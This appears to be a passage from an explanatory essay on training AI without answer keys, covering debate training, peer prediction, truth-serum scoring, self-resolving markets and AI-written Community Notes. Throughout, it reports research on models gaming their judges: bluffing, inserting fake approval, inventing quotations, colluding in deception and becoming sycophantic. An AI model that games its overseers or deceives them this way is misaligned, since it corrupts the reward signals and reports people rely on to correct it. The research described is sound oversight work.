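Elasky and colleagues calculated how a critic would change the incentive to bluff, but they didn't train a model to test it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) describe training a model with a critic at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model acts as the judge and its verdicts serve as the reward.

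In an earlier study, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters on questions about stories. This raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, while training a lone consultant produced no such gain. The debaters had to defend a wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues instead let the model give any answer, and measured whether its answers became more accurate.

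### One model in two roles

Each round of training starts with a competition mathematics problem. The policy, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, first acts as the solver. It reasons privately, then writes a solution ending in a final answer. The same policy then acts as the critic. It receives the problem, the written solution and new instructions, reasons privately again, and writes a short objection.

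Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model, reads the problem, the solution and the objection, and casts eight independent votes on whether the final answer is correct. The solver's reward is its share of the votes, and the critic's reward is the remaining share. If the solver wins six of the eight votes, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.

The training algorithm works by comparing several attempts at the same task, so for each problem it randomly picks one of the two roles to train. It either generates several solutions and has the critic respond to each, or generates several objections to a single solution. Each role therefore gets about half of the training.

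The judge's weights never change, and it votes without using an answer key. The researchers used the true answers only to measure results and to reward correct answers directly in a separate run, which served as an approximate ceiling on performance. The judge alone could solve about two thirds of the problems. The policy started slightly below that level and soon overtook it, so a weaker model was supervising a stronger one. In a post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that a developer would keep only the solver's first answer after training, since the critic's purpose is to make the reward more accurate.

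### How the solver learned to bluff without a critic

Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient to check whether the judge was still judging accurately. Let a be the number of right answers the judge accepts, b the wrong answers it rejects, c the wrong answers it accepts and d the right answers it rejects. The coefficient is (ab − cd) / √((a+c)(a+d)(b+c)(b+d)). A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness scores 0.

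Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 63 of those and 9 of the wrong ones. The judge's coefficient is 0.61, and the solver's average reward is 0.72. If the solver learns to bluff, the judge might accept 69 right answers and 27 wrong ones. The average reward would rise to 0.96 and the coefficient would fall to 0.20, although the solver is no better at mathematics.

Something like this happened when the researchers trained the solver without a critic. Its reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked and then declined, and the judge's reliability fell steadily. The solver had learned to write in an authoritative tone, take unjustified shortcuts and declare that a problem was flawed. It also inserted passages that read as if the judge or an opponent had already approved the solution. These appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost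 all of them by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and mostly repeated the solver's steps.

In one problem, a boss adds nine numbered letters to a pile during the day, and a secretary always types the top one. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunch, and the question is how many orders are possible for the typing left after lunch. The solver assumed that letter 9 would arrive after lunch but before any more typing, counted 128 orders, and repeated that this answer was right. But letter 9 could arrive before lunch or at any point in the afternoon, which gives 704 orders. The judge adopted the solver's assumption and accepted the answer.

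### What the critic changed

With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy levelled off instead of falling. At its best, the solver got 74.74% of new problems right, compared with 72.63% without a critic and 77.30% when trained on true answers. The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on true answers (2.11 of 4.67 percentage points).

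Two more right answers in a hundred is a small gain, but the comparison makes training without a critic look better than it would in practice, because the researchers needed the true answers to find the point where each method was most accurate. A developer without those answers wouldn't know when to stop and would probably train past the peak. Holding accuracy steady is more useful to that developer than a slightly higher maximum.

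The exact figures are less certain than they look, because Kenton and colleagues pooled three runs without a critic and four with one, and the ceiling comes from a single run. They calculated a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

The solver also learned more slowly in the debates. The researchers cut the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) to a quarter to keep the two players stable, and only half of each batch trained the solver. Slower learning may account for some of the delay in judge hacking, and the paper reports no solver-only run at the lower rate. But it can't easily explain everything, because accuracy in the debates stopped rising about 40% of the way through.

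The solver and critic can stay evenly matched while both improve at the same pace. To check whether each was still learning, the researchers tested each version of the solver against slightly older and newer critics, and did the same for the critic. The solver kept improving until about 40% of the way through training and the critic until about 25%.

Some of what the critic learned was useful. In one problem that asked for the smallest value of an expression, the solver used a number that the conditions ruled out. The critic pointed this out in a few sentences, and the judge rejected the answer after a long calculation of its own. The critic also learned to identify skipped steps and unjustified claims. But it learned to quibble about wording too, for instance whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, which won it some votes but rarely a majority.

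### A weaker judge and a chance to reply

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve a problem itself. They also tried a longer debate in which the solver could answer the critic's objection. With this judge, reliability held up worst without a critic, better with one, and best when the solver could reply. Accuracy followed the same order. Adding the reply didn't help the standard judge, apparently because it was already reliable enough.

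Training with the weakened judge and the extra round produced a solver nearly as accurate as the one trained with the standard judge and a single objection. The weakened judge's reliability started lower than the standard judge's but declined at about the same rate. The researchers suggest that how fast a judge deteriorates may matter more than how good it is at the start. If so, a developer could make up for a weak judge partly by improving the debate.

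The arguments were worse. When the solver could not reply, the critic mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem. Software checked every quotation in the experiments with hidden stories, but nothing checked them here, and the judge was easily swayed. When the solver could reply, it also wrote in capital letters and made accusations. The judge still paid more attention to the mathematics, perhaps because it had heard both sides.

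### Instructions to mislead

In another set of runs, the researchers told the solver to write a convincing solution with a hidden mistake and a wrong final answer. Its accuracy started much lower than that of a solver with ordinary instructions, and it sometimes wrote that it was supposed to give a wrong answer. During training it learned to ignore the instruction, and it reached about the same peak accuracy as the ordinary solver. Presumably solving the problem was an easier way to win votes than hiding an error.

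The solver overcame its instructions with and without a critic, so this was mostly due to the judge's rewards. The critic mattered more when the judge was weak. Without a critic, the solver later began to fool the judge, which it did not do in the debates. Kenton and colleagues also say that an instruction is a mild test, because a model that had learned a habit of deceiving in earlier training might be harder to correct.

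The critic, by contrast, became less honest. Its default instructions were to put the truth first and confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but by the end it rarely conceded. Critics instructed to present the strongest case against the solver ended up behaving the same way. The reward overrode the instructions in both roles, making a dishonest solver more accurate and an honest critic more willing to bluff.

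### Critics that win by bluffing

In preliminary runs with no limit on length, the critic's objections grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long arguments. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy collapsed. The solver probably had nothing left to learn from, because when the judge rejects every attempt at a problem, correct attempts receive no more reward than incorrect ones.

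The researchers fixed this by penalizing objections that exceeded a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. All three limits gave similar results, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. They also acknowledge that a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain. A developer with no answer key would notice a critic that wins nearly every debate, but could hardly tell whether a word limit was stopping bluffs or cutting off good objections.

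Lyu and colleagues hope that, before training, developers will screen judges for the weaknesses a policy is likely to exploit. The screening could include a test for bias towards long objections, but it can only cover tricks somebody has thought of.

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in which the critic did exploit the judge. They trained a Qwen3 model on competition mathematics, with a weaker model as judge. The critic learned to attack every solution, good or bad, in harsh, emotive language, and the judge rejected correct answers more and more often. In a longer version of the debate, the critic first agreed with the solution and then condemned it in the final speech, when the solver could no longer reply.

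The solver's accuracy still rose. Training with a biased judge can improve the solver because only the differences in reward between attempts matter. If the judge rejects 80% of right answers and 95% of wrong ones, a right answer earns 0.20 on average and a wrong one 0.05. Training will continue to favour right answers as long as some difference remains. But the judge's verdicts become nearly useless for telling whether a particular answer is correct.

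Kenton and colleagues attribute the different outcomes partly to the difficulty of the problems. The Qwen3 model could already solve most of its problems before training, so Wells and colleagues cut its reasoning short to leave room for improvement. A critic that mostly sees right answers seldom has an honest objection to make, so it can earn reward almost only by bluffing. DeepMind used harder problems and more capable models, and it limited the critic to 150 words, while the critic in the Qwen3 experiment could write several hundred. Both basic designs gave the critic the last word, so that alone can't explain the difference. The word limit probably explains part of it, since DeepMind's critic also dominated when it had no limit. It is unclear how much the harder problems contributed.

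Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that the critic may lie, much as a lawyer may argue a case without believing it, because only the solver's answer is kept after training. But the solver and the critic share the same weights, and the same post warns that a model rewarded for tampering with tests may come to believe more generally that the ends justify the means. By that reasoning, a model that spends half its training learning to bluff as a critic might also become less honest elsewhere. Kenton and colleagues leave the effects of debate training on deception to future work.

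### Whether the critic has to learn

Training only the solver, with a fixed critic, would take less compute. In preliminary runs, this did no better than having no critic, and Kenton and colleagues concluded that the critic has to be trained alongside the solver.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, found otherwise in 2026 by selecting among a model's outputs to imitate training. For each of 28 problems in programming, formal proof and grid puzzles, its researchers had a model generate 50 solutions and 50 objections to each, and a weaker model acted as judge and scored every pair. Taking the best-scoring of ten random solutions imitates a solver trained to get high scores from the judge, and taking the most damaging of ten objections imitates a trained critic. On the programming problems, selecting solutions without a critic lowered accuracy even as the judge's scores rose. Adding a critic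 reversed this effect, but selecting the most damaging objections made almost no further difference.

The two findings may be compatible. A critic that keeps learning should be most useful when a solver learns, over thousands of problems, which errors a fixed critic overlooks, and selection can't show what happens then. The group also says its method could have missed a small benefit.

Even a critic that recognises errors may not be able to convince the judge of them. In one experiment, Kenton and colleagues froze the solver and trained the critic with the true answers. The critic learned to classify solutions correctly when rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge rarely changed its verdict.

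Debaters may learn better by cooperating than by opposing each other. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, study debaters who don't know the judge's standard and have to infer it from the verdicts. The paper gives cases in which opposed debaters never learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters learn them after only a fixed number of mistakes. The cooperating critic still raises counterarguments, but chooses them to get the most informative verdict.

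Lechner and colleagues also prove that a few bad verdicts can leave the learner with a much higher error rate than the judge. In ordinary online learning, where a learner sees the supposedly right answer after each guess, its error rate can eventually fall to that of the feedback, so if 1% of the feedback is wrong, the learner ends up wrong about 1% of the time. In debate, the learner's error rate remains a multiple of the judge's for some problems, and that multiple can be arbitrarily large. These worst cases don't predict what happens in mathematics training, but they are a reason not to assume that a mostly reliable judge produces an equally reliable model.

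### From mathematics to questions nobody can check

Mathematics makes judging easier in one respect, because the judge can redo the calculation. The standard judge often did, sometimes at great length, and could have solved many of the problems without any debate. A judge can't check a historical claim this way, such as whether a medieval treaty caused a war. The weakened judge is probably a better model of weak feedback, and the critic won votes from it with invented quotations.

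In another respect, mathematics may make debate look less useful than it is. The judge had to decide only whether the final answer was right, and a solution with a faulty step can still end in the right number. Even after the critic exposed a mistake, the judge might therefore have had to solve the problem itself. If the task were to judge an argument instead, one serious flaw could be enough to reject it.

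When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of the data, judge hacking set in faster, and the solver's skill at pleasing the judge carried over to new problems better than its skill at mathematics did. The researchers explain that a judge has much the same weaknesses on every question, whereas each problem needs its own mathematics. A model that learns to bluff on a few uncheckable questions could therefore do so on many others.

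Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect that developers will increasingly use existing models to judge the training of new ones, with people designing the rules and auditing the results. Carro and colleagues are wary of this because debate mostly failed to help their weaker model judges. For tasks without an answer key, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest measuring success with a stronger model that takes no part in training. That would reveal tricks that fool only the weaker judge, but not errors both models share.

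Developers could also change how they reward the critic. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) describes a critic for writing tasks that have no correct answer. The critic's reward depends on whether it names a real weakness, whether the writing model acts on the criticism, and whether that aspect of the text then improves. A critic that only bluffs should earn little reward. But a model still has to judge whether the weakness was real, and the critic may learn to exploit that judge too.

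### What the solver's confidence costs it

The DeepMind study measures the solver's accuracy and the judge's reliability, but neither measures how well the solver's stated confidence matches its chance of being right. As in other debates, a hesitant error loses as much as a confident one. Without a critic, an authoritative tone even helped errors win. The critic reduced the reward for errors in general, including confident ones, whereas human peers forgive a mistake more readily when the speaker was hesitant.

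A developer could combine debate with a calibration reward by having the solver state a probability and scoring it against the judge's votes, though Kenton and colleagues didn't try this. The solver's confidence would be only as trustworthy as those votes, and debate's greatest strength in this study was keeping them reliable.

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) comes closest, with a version of the prover-estimator debate in which one player, the estimator, must state probabilities. Two copies of a Llama model with 1 billion weights debated questions about long stories, and much larger models checked the final small claims. The estimator lost points according to the Brier score, and the prover earned reward for exposing its miscalibration. The players exploited the estimator's weaknesses or exchanged claims that conveyed nothing, rather than settling into truthful argument. Guan and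 Hou blame a mismatch between the strategies prescribed in theory and those found in training. They also argue that the models' small size isn't the whole explanation, but experiments with a single small model can't establish this, especially since the untrained estimator sometimes failed to state a valid probability.

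## Scoring models by how well their answers predict one another

Peer prediction scores an answer by how much it helps to predict other participants' answers. Unlike every method described so far, it doesn't need an answer key, an event or a judge to decide whether a claim is right.

The idea comes from product reviews. A website can't check whether a diner had a bad meal, so it might pay diners whose ratings match the next diner's. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, explained why this fails. In a restaurant version of their example, the restaurant is equally likely to be good or mediocre, and diners enjoy 85% of meals at a good restaurant and 45% at a mediocre one. A diner who has just had a bad meal should conclude that the restaurant is probably mediocre, but there is still a 54% chance that the next diner will enjoy the food. If she is paid for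 matching the next rating, she will report a good meal.

Miller and colleagues proposed that the website use each diner's rating to forecast another diner's, and pay the first diner by the logarithmic score of that forecast. The website forecasts a 54% chance that the other diner will report a good meal if the first diner reports a bad one, and a 71% chance if she reports a good one. After a bad meal, she also believes the chance is 54%, so honesty gives her a better expected score (−0.69) than lying (−0.75). She doesn't have to calculate anything, as long as she trusts the website to do it properly.

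Honest reporting is then an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying while everyone else is honest. But there are other equilibria. If all the diners report good meals whatever they ate, each scores −0.34, which is better than the −0.63 that honest diners average. The website also has to know all the percentages in advance.

### Surprisingly common answers

The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, removes the need to know the percentages. Respondents answer a question and also predict how everyone else will answer it. To score an answer, the method divides the share of people who gave it by the share that respondents typically predicted, then takes the logarithm. A separate score rewards accurate predictions. If 30% of people say they have cheated on their taxes and the typical prediction was 20%, each person who said so scores ln(0.30/0.20), or +0.41. Answering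 honestly raises a respondent's expected score because people's own opinions are evidence of how common those opinions are. Someone who holds a view should expect other people, on average, to underestimate how many share it.

The same score can reward a minority that knows the right answer. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) mentions a well-known test question, whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because it is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose 65% say yes and expect 90% of people to agree with them. The other 35% know the answer and the common mistake, so they expect 70% to say yes. The typical prediction for "no" is then about 15%, but 35% say it, so they score +0.87 each, while the majority score -0.24 each. This works only if enough people know the right answer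 and realise that others don't.

*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* describes studies in which people reported which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items did not exist. The scores heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise invented items, and people paid according to their scores were more truthful.

These schemes suit ratings and multiple-choice answers, because nobody can usefully predict the exact wording of another person's paragraph. But a language model can assign a probability to any text, including one person's review given another's. Lu and colleagues used these probabilities to score reviews of scientific papers. Human reviews scored higher on average than GPT-4's, which scored higher than GPT-3.5's. Two reviews can help predict each other merely because they share a style or repeat the paper's abstract, so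 the researchers had a model rewrite the reviews in a uniform style. In one version, they also gave credit only for what a review added to the abstract.

### A small model as the forecaster

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply peer prediction to the answers of language models. Several participants answer the same question. In each round one of them is the source, whose answer earns the score, and another is the target. A third model, the expert, estimates how likely the target's exact answer is, once without seeing the source's answer and once after reading it. To learn how the two participants tend to answer, it first reads their replies to three earlier questions. The source earns

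log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer).

Every participant takes both roles with every other, and its final score is its average as a source.

Suppose an honest answer raises the expert's probability that the target will give a particular reply from 50% to 80%, and the target does give that reply 80% of the time. The source scores ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 when the target gives that reply and -0.92 otherwise, which averages +0.19. An uninformative answer leaves the expert at 50% and scores 0. If the source reverses its answer, the expert assigns 80% to the less likely reply, and the source scores -0.64 on average.

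The source states no probability in this example, but its confidence can still affect the loss. If it writes "certainly" and the expert takes that to mean 99%, the source loses 3.9 points when the target disagrees. If a hesitant answer moves the expert only to 60%, it loses 0.2. In principle, the source loses far more for a confident error than for a tentative one, as a person would among human peers. However, the loss depends on whether the target disagrees, so the source earns a reward for a confident error that the target shares. Qiu and colleagues didn't measure whether their training improved calibration.

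### What the theorem guarantees

Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty by all participants and experts is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher score. This is mainly because altering an answer by a fixed rule can't add information about what the others believe and usually removes some, so both false and vague answers score lower.

The proof assumes that all the models share the same view of how one participant's belief relates to another's, and that any participant that deceives does so alone. Although no equilibrium yields a higher reward than honesty, some may yield the same reward. For example, if every participant reversed every yes-or-no answer and the expert learned to expect this, the answers would predict one another just as well as before.

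A second theorem covers models with different views, if there are many experts and participants from the same population. Suppose there are four possible answers, the models' probabilities for an answer differ by at most a factor of 2.7, and one participant's answer changes the probability of another's by at most the same factor. The theorem then requires nearly 1,500 experts and as many participants to be 95% sure that lying gains at most 0.1 points. Far fewer may be enough in practice, but the guarantee doesn't cover the training experiment, which had one expert and four participants.

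### Recovering from training in deception

For that experiment, Qiu and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. They then tried to repair it without using any correct answers. They had four copies of the ordinary model answer questions from a set of about 37,000 in mathematics, science, law and other subjects, and they told one of the four to give false but convincing answers. The expert was SmolLM-135M, about a sixtieth of their size. The researchers then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train the damaged model to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones.

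The model regained most of the lost accuracy. It regained less when the researchers chose the pairs by a judge's ratings instead, even when the judge had 7 billion weights. Recovering the accuracy was easier than it sounds, though, because the original model had already learned the right answers and three of the four participants were trying to give them. The same training had little effect on an ordinary Llama model. So the method can make a model give answers it has already learned, but this experiment provides no evidence that it teaches the model anything new.

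In other tests, the researchers left the models unchanged and checked whether the scores could be used to distinguish honest participants from deceptive ones. A model judge did worse than random guessing when the deceivers were 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert, and it generally worked better as the size gap grew. Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror. A capable juror can work out the answer with little help from a witness, so honest and lying witnesses score about the same. Their scores differ more when the juror is weak and depends on the witness.

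That explanation also implies that a capable expert may be a bad choice, and another of their tests supports this. It measured how strongly an answer's score correlated with its correctness, for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion weights.

| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion weights | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.36 billion | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
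| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

All of these correlations are low, partly because a correlation with a right-or-wrong outcome tends to be low even when the scores are useful. Whether they are positive or negative matters more. With the largest expert, wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones, so training on those scores would have made the model worse.

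The size gap between the expert and the participants doesn't determine how well the method works either. When the researchers compared an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model, the honest one scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the pairing. The lowest figure came from an expert smaller than the participants. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several experts on questions with known answers and keeping the best. This is sensible, but it requires the known answers that the method was meant to do without.

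### When honest reports are enough

When a model knows the answer but has a reason to give another, an honest answer is also a correct one. This happens with sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they seem to want to hear. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used the Bayesian truth serum to train it away. They took 800 true-or-false questions, each accompanied by a user's opinion, and had a small model answer each question 64 times. Each reply included a prediction of the percentage of people who would say "true". The truth serum scored each reply using the other 63 as its peers, and that score was the reply's reward.

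The user's opinion changed the model's answer on 23% of test questions before training and 4% afterwards. Accuracy under this pressure rose from 80% to 93%. The training used no correct answers. Fine-tuning on correct answers did about as well or slightly better, using about an eightieth of the computing.

The theory doesn't fully account for this success. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that a sycophantic reply scores lower on average than an honest one if the group is large enough, and that the difference comes entirely from the score for surprisingly common answers. Yet when they trained the model only on the score for accurate predictions, which doesn't depend on the answer, sycophancy fell almost as much. When they used only the score for surprisingly common answers, the model gave the same answer to nearly everything. A variant called the robust Bayesian truth serum, which has a stronger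 guarantee for small groups, didn't reduce sycophancy. Three other small models hardly improved on the same questions under the original reward. The researchers trained each version only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

Mytsyk and colleagues state that their reward depends on the model's own belief, whether or not that belief is correct, and that a group that always stated the opposite of its belief would score just as well as an honest one. They expect training to produce honesty because the model starts out mostly honest, and any gradual move towards reversing its answers would pass through mixtures of honest and reversed answers that score worse.

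### When the participants share a mistake

A model that honestly reports a false belief still makes a false claim. Suppose three of four models believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia and the fourth knows that it is Canberra. The expert starts at 50% for each city and moves to 80% on whichever one the source names. The fourth model's answer loses 0.92 points against each of the other three. Each mistaken model gains 0.47 against each of the two that agree with it and loses 0.92 against the fourth, for an average of +0.01. Training on these scores would teach all four to say Sydney. If the expert already expected every model to say Sydney, that answer would score about 0, so the scores would not correct it.

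Qiu and colleagues suggest that a well-informed model could do better than this, because someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong. The fourth model might answer "Canberra, although many people think it is Sydney", and the expert could use the second half of that sentence to predict the other three answers. The truthful answer would then earn a good score. But this requires the model to know about the misconception and mention it, and the expert to use that information in its predictions, which may be too difficult for an expert with only 135 million weights.

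Models share mistakes often enough for this to matter. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) tested on five benchmarks whether polling many answers makes models more truthful when nobody can check the answers. Polling did not consistently improve accuracy, even with 25 times the computation of a single answer. A later version of the study, *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, explains that the models often agreed because they were making the same mistakes. Even models from different families can agree on a wrong answer because they follow the same convention. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), all four members of a panel gave an energy per mole, while the answer key gave it per gram.

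Unlike polling, peer prediction rewards information the expert didn't already have, so a model can't score well just by repeating the obvious. Qiu and colleagues also checked that their method wasn't simply favouring the majority. It still detected deception when the participants came from different model families, and when there were as many deceptive participants as honest ones. But peer prediction and polling both use only the participants' answers, so neither can detect an error that all the participants share.

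How well the scores tracked accuracy depended on the subject. In mathematics, physics and biology, the correlation between models' average scores and their average accuracy was between 0.75 and 0.82. In the humanities it was 0.02, so the scores gave almost no indication of which models were right. In general knowledge it was −0.56, meaning higher scores went with lower accuracy. Qiu and colleagues suggest that this is because models disagree less in their background assumptions about scientific subjects. The method did best in mathematics and the sciences, where developers can often check answers by other means.

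Answers can also predict each other for reasons that have nothing to do with truth. Two models that share a political outlook will often agree about a tax policy, and an expert can use this pattern to predict one from the other. A similar problem affects unsupervised elicitation, a group of methods that try to draw out what a model knows without labelled answers. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that no method tested performed reliably well on data sets built to make something other than truth more conspicuous to the model. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) includes a deliberately impossible case. The researchers asked the model which of two poems was better, without telling it that they preferred whichever mentioned the sun, and their method did no better than guessing.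 A scheme based on agreement may likewise reward some other distinction if truth isn't the one that stands out to the participants.

### When several participants deceive

The theorem does not cover participants that deceive together, and Qiu and colleagues call this an unsolved problem. They tested collusion with four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, instructing one, two or three of them to deceive. When the expert was Mistral-7B, a model of nearly the same size, a single deceiver scored worse than the honest copies, but deceivers scored better when they made up half or more of the copies.

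A much smaller expert, SmolLM-360M, did better. It still gave honest copies higher scores when two of the four copies were deceptive, but the results were mixed when three were. The researchers also calculated what each honest copy would have scored if it alone had switched to lying. In every group, honest copies scored higher overall than they would have by lying, even when three of the four copies were deceptive. This matters for training, which depends on whether a model would gain by changing its own answer.

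These deceivers each invented their own falsehoods without agreeing on a story, though the falsehoods were probably similar because the models had the same weights and instructions. Models that had learned to tell the same lie would be easier for one another to predict, and so harder to catch. Copies of a model could learn to do this during training without communicating, because every copy receives the same updates.

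### Markets that settle themselves

An ordinary prediction market can't pay its traders until an event settles the question. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes paying them according to the final forecast instead. Traders arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts, and add what they know by changing the probability. After each forecast, the market has a fixed chance of closing. If that chance is 5%, the market lasts for 20 traders on average, but nobody knows in advance who will be last. Traders who arrived well before the end earn more the further they moved the probability towards the final forecast, and the last few receive a flat fee.

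Suppose Ann moves the market from 50% to 70%. In the ordinary market described earlier, she would win 34 points if the event happened and lose 51 if it didn't. In this market, if the final forecast is 90%, she receives 90% of the first amount minus 10% of the second, or about 25 points. If the final forecast is 40%, she loses 17. If she had moved the market to 99% and the final forecast was 40%, she would have lost 207. This market therefore penalizes overconfidence nearly as severely as one with a real outcome, even though nobody ever learns the answer.

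Ann might try to mislead later traders so that the final forecast comes out near hers. If enough people trade after her, each with their own information, her false forecast will hardly affect the final one. Traders near the end would have more influence on it, so they receive a flat fee. If everyone repeats the opening price, nobody has improved on it and everyone earns zero. This removes the temptation to profit by all giving the same answer, which Miller and colleagues' diners face.

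Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest forecasting is an equilibrium if the traders are perfectly rational, start from the same view and have pieces of information that are independent of one another given the truth. The last condition is the hardest for language models to meet. Twenty people who each interviewed a different witness to an accident come close to meeting it, but twenty copies of one model that learned about the accident from the same newspaper article don't. If the article is wrong, each copy will treat the earlier forecasts as new evidence for its own view, the market will end near certainty on the wrong answer, and the copies that pushed it there will profit. The researchers also note that experiments with similar schemes have been limited, with mixed results.

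### Paying for evidence

A price also doesn't show why traders believe what they do. *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) proposes a market where traders can submit forecasts, evidence or both, and where the evidence can settle the question. Its main example is a market on which of several language models is best at a particular task. Each piece of evidence is a test question with its answer, and it counts in favor of every model that answers correctly. Traders earn more for evidence they submit while the market is uncertain.

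The market closes once it has collected a set number of pieces of evidence, say 100 questions. It then picks the winner at random, with better odds for models that more of the evidence supports. If one model gets 70 of the questions right and another 50, the first might have an 88% chance of winning. One more correct answer would raise that chance by only about a percentage point, so a trader who has bet on the second model gains little by hiding a question that favours the first. Hossain and colleagues use this to prove that honest forecasts and full disclosure are very nearly the best strategy whatever the other traders do, whereas in a self-resolving market honesty is safe only if the others are honest too.

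Settling a question by evidence also lets outsiders inspect the result. If a market ranks a model best at summarising contracts, a sceptical lawyer can read the 100 questions. But somebody has to check that the answers submitted with them are right. For a claim about the causes of a war, that person would also have to decide which side each document supports.

Hossain and colleagues considered using peer prediction to check evidence but rejected it, because the people checking may also have bet on the result, and the usual guarantees don't cover that. They assign the checking to a language model instead. Traders who disagree with its verdict can put up a stake to have the case reviewed. This gives them a reason to look for bad evidence, much as the chemist's rivals have a reason to look for her mistakes. However, the model's verdict stands unless somebody disputes it, so a trader could still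 profit from false evidence that the model accepts and nobody else checks.

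## AI fact-checkers rated by people on Community Notes

Community Notes, a program on the social network X, adds short, sourced corrections to misleading posts, for instance that a video of a flood is three years old. Volunteers write the notes and rate each other's, and a note appears to the public only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. AI accounts have also written notes since September 2025, but only people can rate them. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of the notes that the public saw, according to the news site Indicator.

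### How ratings become a score

Raters mark a note helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, which was the program's original name, describe the formula that combines these ratings. It predicts the rating r that user u gives to note n:

r = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the general tendency to call notes helpful and i_u is the rater's leniency. The rater's viewpoint is f_u and the note's slant is f_n, so their product is positive when the two match and negative when they clash. The algorithm estimates all of these from the ratings alone, without asking anyone about politics, but in practice f_u follows the left-right divide. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's score, which has to reach about 0.4 for the note to appear.

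Suppose μ and leniency add up to 0.4 for every rater, and viewpoints are −1 on the left and +1 on the right. If ninety people on the left call a note helpful and ten on the right call it unhelpful, the formula gives the note a slant of −0.5 and a score of 0.1 (0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 1 for the left, and 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0 for the right). A second note, which 85% of raters on each side call helpful, gets a slant of 0 and a score of 0.45. Only the second note appears, even though a larger share of raters called the first one helpful.

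The algorithm also pulls every score towards zero. This matters most for notes with few ratings, as Li and Bakker (2026) explain in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*. If the pull were as strong as five extra ratings in favour of a zero score, the second note would score 0.30 after 10 ratings and 0.43 after 100.

Raters can lose influence too. According to Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, a person's ratings get full weight only if at least 66% of the ratings they made before a note's verdict matched that verdict. As in peer prediction, this can penalize a rater who is right when the consensus is wrong.

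### Earning and losing the right to write

Human volunteers earn the right to write notes by first rating other people's notes well. For AI accounts, X published little about the conditions until September 2026, when Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, set out the rules. (They work for SpaceXAI, the company behind the program.)

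A new AI account begins with practice notes that nobody rates. Of its latest 50, at least 95% must have working links and 98% must pass a filter for abuse. ClaimOpinion, a small model trained on past ratings, also checks whether the notes address the post's claim without adding opinion. None of these tests checks whether a note is true. Of the 65 accounts that had begun the process, 32 went on to publish a note for rating.

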